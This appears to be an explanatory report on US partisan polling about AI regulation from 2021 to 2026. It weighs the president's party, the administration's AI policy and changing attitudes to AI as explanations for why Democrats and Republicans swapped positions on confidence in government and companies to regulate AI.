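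| % more concerned that government will go too far, November 2021 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic exoskeletons (powered frames worn for heavy work) | 67 | 33 |
| Driverless cars | 59 | 31 at most |
| Facial recognition by police | 59 | 36 |
| Social media algorithms that look for false information | 56 | 34 |

Most Republicans also feared too much regulation of the other two technologies in the survey, brain implants and gene editing of babies. Across all six technologies, an average of 61% of Republicans feared too much regulation and 64% of Democrats feared too little, according to NHPR's public radio report *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022).

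Most Republicans feared too much regulation in the 2021 survey but too little in the 2023 and 2024 surveys. A change of president can't explain this shift, because Joe Biden was president during all three. Even in 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Anderson and Bishop (2025) in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

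Republicans may have changed their minds after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the difference may also come from the questions. People asked about driverless cars may think of a particular industry and the federal agency that would write its rules, and Republicans were much less keen than Democrats on that agency. In the same survey, 66% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans wanted the federal government to play a major role in setting standards for driverless cars, and 20% of Republicans wanted it to play none. People asked about AI in general can imagine whatever rules they would like. If that is why the parties agreed in 2024, their agreement could weaken once Congress debates a specific bill.

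### The reversal on confidence

The parties' answers on confidence in government's ability to regulate AI changed far more. Republicans were the more sceptical party in 2024, but Democrats were by 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| % who lack confidence | August 2024 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, in government | 70 | 61 | −9 |
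| Democrats, in government | 54 | 74 | +20 |
| Republicans, in companies | 60 | 53 | −7 |
| Democrats, in companies | 59 | 65 | +6 |

On government, the gap between the parties reversed, from 16 points to 13 points the other way. On companies, the parties went from level to 12 points apart. None of these changes is likely to be due to chance. Each party makes up a little under half of the sample, so its margin of error is about 2.3 points in each survey, and a change of more than about 3.3 points is probably real.

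Republicans became less sceptical, but most of them still lacked confidence in both government and companies in 2026.

The party figures also explain the overall results. In the February 2026 survey, 46% of adults were Republicans and 49% were Democrats, according to the topline from Pew Research Center (2026). If the mix was about the same in 2024, the two parties together should have changed the national figures by

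government: 0.46 × (−9) + 0.49 × 20 ≈ +5.7 points

companies: 0.46 × (−7) + 0.49 × 6 ≈ −0.3 points.

The published national changes are +5 points for government and 0 for companies, which are close to these estimates given rounding and the 5% of adults with no party. Democrats therefore account for the whole national rise in distrust of government. The figure for companies stayed at 59% because the two parties moved by about the same amount in opposite directions.

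The party gap had already reversed by March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. In Pew's survey that month, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 38% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats did not. The survey used a different answer scale from the one in the table, so the direction of the gap can be compared but the percentages can't. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union than the United States to regulate AI, with 54% trusting the EU, compared with a third of Republicans.

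### Trust and the president's party

The simplest explanation is that people trust the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency. For decades, Pew and other pollsters have asked people how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) compiles the answers and finds that since the 1970s, trust has been consistently higher among people in the president's party.

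| % who trust the federal government always or most of the time | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35 | 15 | 9 |
| Republicans | 11 | 20 | 26 |

These changes resemble those on AI. Democrats moved further than Republicans on both questions, and the party gap reversed within weeks of the inauguration. Another survey found an even larger change among Republicans, whose trust in the federal government rose from 10% to 42% in a year, according to E&E News' *Only 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds*. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* describes such changes as typical.

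The reversal can even come before a new president takes office. In a CBS/New York Times poll that Bell includes, 31% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats trusted the government in October 1992, when the Republican George H. W. Bush was president. When the same pollsters asked again in mid-January 1993, days before Bill Clinton's inauguration, the shares were 21% and 26%. Clinton had not yet made any policy as president, although people may have been reacting to what they expected him to do.

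Trust in the United States to regulate AI also differed by political ideology abroad. In 15 of the 25 countries Pew studied, people on the right were more likely than those on the left to trust it. In Australia, 53% of people on the right did, compared with 15% of those on the left. This difference could reflect views of American AI policy, though general views of the Trump administration seem a more likely reason.

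The president's party explains the figures on companies less well. Confidence in companies rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats, even though the change of president in January 2025 did not change who ran the companies. Perhaps people feel better about institutions in general when their side is in power, or expect a president they like to keep companies in line. Both explanations are plausible, but neither follows from the long series on trust in government.

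### The Trump administration's AI policy

The other main explanation is that people were reacting to the administration's actions on AI and its closeness to the industry. On his first day back in office Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and the heads of several large technology companies attended his inauguration.

Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* describes a split in the Republican Party between its populist wing and its allies in Silicon Valley. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have restricted states' power to regulate AI. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. But The Next Web reported that in 2026 there was still no coherent federal framework for AI, and the administration had scrapped a planned executive order. Fortune reported that by October 2026 the leaders of some AI companies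 were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but Trump resisted because he thought it would give China an advantage.

If policy was the cause, Democrats who wanted more regulation should have lost confidence in government and in companies that seemed to have influence with the president. Both happened, so this explanation fits the figures on companies better than the first one does.

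An older Pew result suggests that views of technology companies depend on whose side the companies seem to be on. In 2021, 84% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats had little or no confidence in social media companies to use algorithms appropriately to find false information, Rainie and colleagues report. Republicans were also more likely to think these algorithms were leading to the censorship of political viewpoints (86%, compared with 58% of Democrats). The confidence question covered only one use of algorithms by social media companies, so its figures can't be compared with the later ones, but it does show that Republicans don't always trust big business more than Democrats do.

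Policy explains the rise in Republicans' confidence in government less well. More than half of Republicans feared too little regulation in 2024, so an administration that opposed slowing AI down should have disappointed many of them. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI in September 2026. If about 46% of adults are Republicans, then at least about a third of Republicans did not approve, even if all the approval came from Republicans. But a Republican who thinks that effective regulation means light regulation could have gained confidence because of the policy.

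The timing is also some evidence against policy as an explanation for the reversal. The party gap had reversed by March 2025, before the moratorium vote and most of the administration's other decisions on AI. The inauguration and the revocation of the executive order on AI came earlier, but few voters are likely to have followed the revocation.

### A change in attitudes to AI itself

Republicans' and Democrats' feelings about AI changed too. The share of Republicans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%, according to Anderson and Bishop. YouGov (2026) found in February that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI. In many countries, people who are excited about AI also tend to trust those who regulate it, so these changes could have affected the answers on confidence.

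The effect was probably small. One of the wider gaps that Pew Research Center reports is in Brazil, where 58% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. If the gap among Republicans were that wide, moving 9% of them from concerned to excited would raise their trust by about

0.09 × 28 ≈ 2.5 points.

That is well below the 9-point change on government and the 7-point change on companies. Partisanship may also explain the change in feelings, since Republicans could have warmed to AI because their president promotes it.

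### Why the surveys can't separate the explanations

The president and AI policy changed at the same time, and Pew asked its confidence questions once before the change and once after. The two surveys can't show how Democrats would have answered under a Republican president who regulated AI strictly or a Democratic one who left the industry alone. Pew also didn't ask people the reasons for their answers.

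The president's party probably explains most of the change in answers about government, because similar changes have often occurred on questions unrelated to AI. The change in answers about companies is smaller and seems to need a further explanation, the obvious one being the industry's ties to the administration. Both explanations are inferences rather than findings of the surveys.

Pew's raw data might allow a better test, because both surveys drew on the same panel and some people probably answered both. If policy was the main cause, the Democrats who lost confidence in government should mostly be those who had said in 2024 that it would not go far enough in regulating AI. If the president's party was the main cause, Democrats who feared too much regulation should have lost confidence at about the same rate as those who feared too little.

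### Whether both parties still want more regulation

Polls from 2026 suggest that answers differ by party. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought government had done too little to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October found larger majorities. Navigator Research found majorities in both parties the same month.

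| % who gave this answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government will not go far enough (McClain and colleagues) | August 2024 | 64 | 55 | 9 |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Government is doing too little (Millman) | October 2026 | 86 | 68 | 18 |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research) | October 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 |

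The Republican majority in the Annenberg survey is narrow. With roughly 600 Republicans in the sample, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the true share could be slightly below half. The two October polls make that less likely.

All three gaps are wider than the one Pew found in 2024, but differences in question wording may explain this. The Annenberg and Southern California questions, unlike Pew's, asked people to judge government's record, which in 2026 meant the record of a Republican administration. That gave Democrats more reason than Republicans to be critical, whatever rules they wanted. Navigator, which found the smallest of the three gaps, asked whether people wanted more regulation, not how well government had done. The parties may have moved apart since 2024, but measuring by how much would require repeating Pew's question.

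Democrats and Republicans also agree on some of the reasons for regulating AI. Similar shares of both parties told the AP-NORC Center in September 2026 that government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers, as Labow reports. Limiting environmental harm mattered more to Democrats, and competing with other countries mattered more to Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to think AI was developing too quickly, by 76% to 54%.

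Party matters much more when people are asked who should be in charge. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight issues better than he had. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with about 75 points on immigration and the economy, but it was still nearly three times the gap in the same survey on whether government had done too little.
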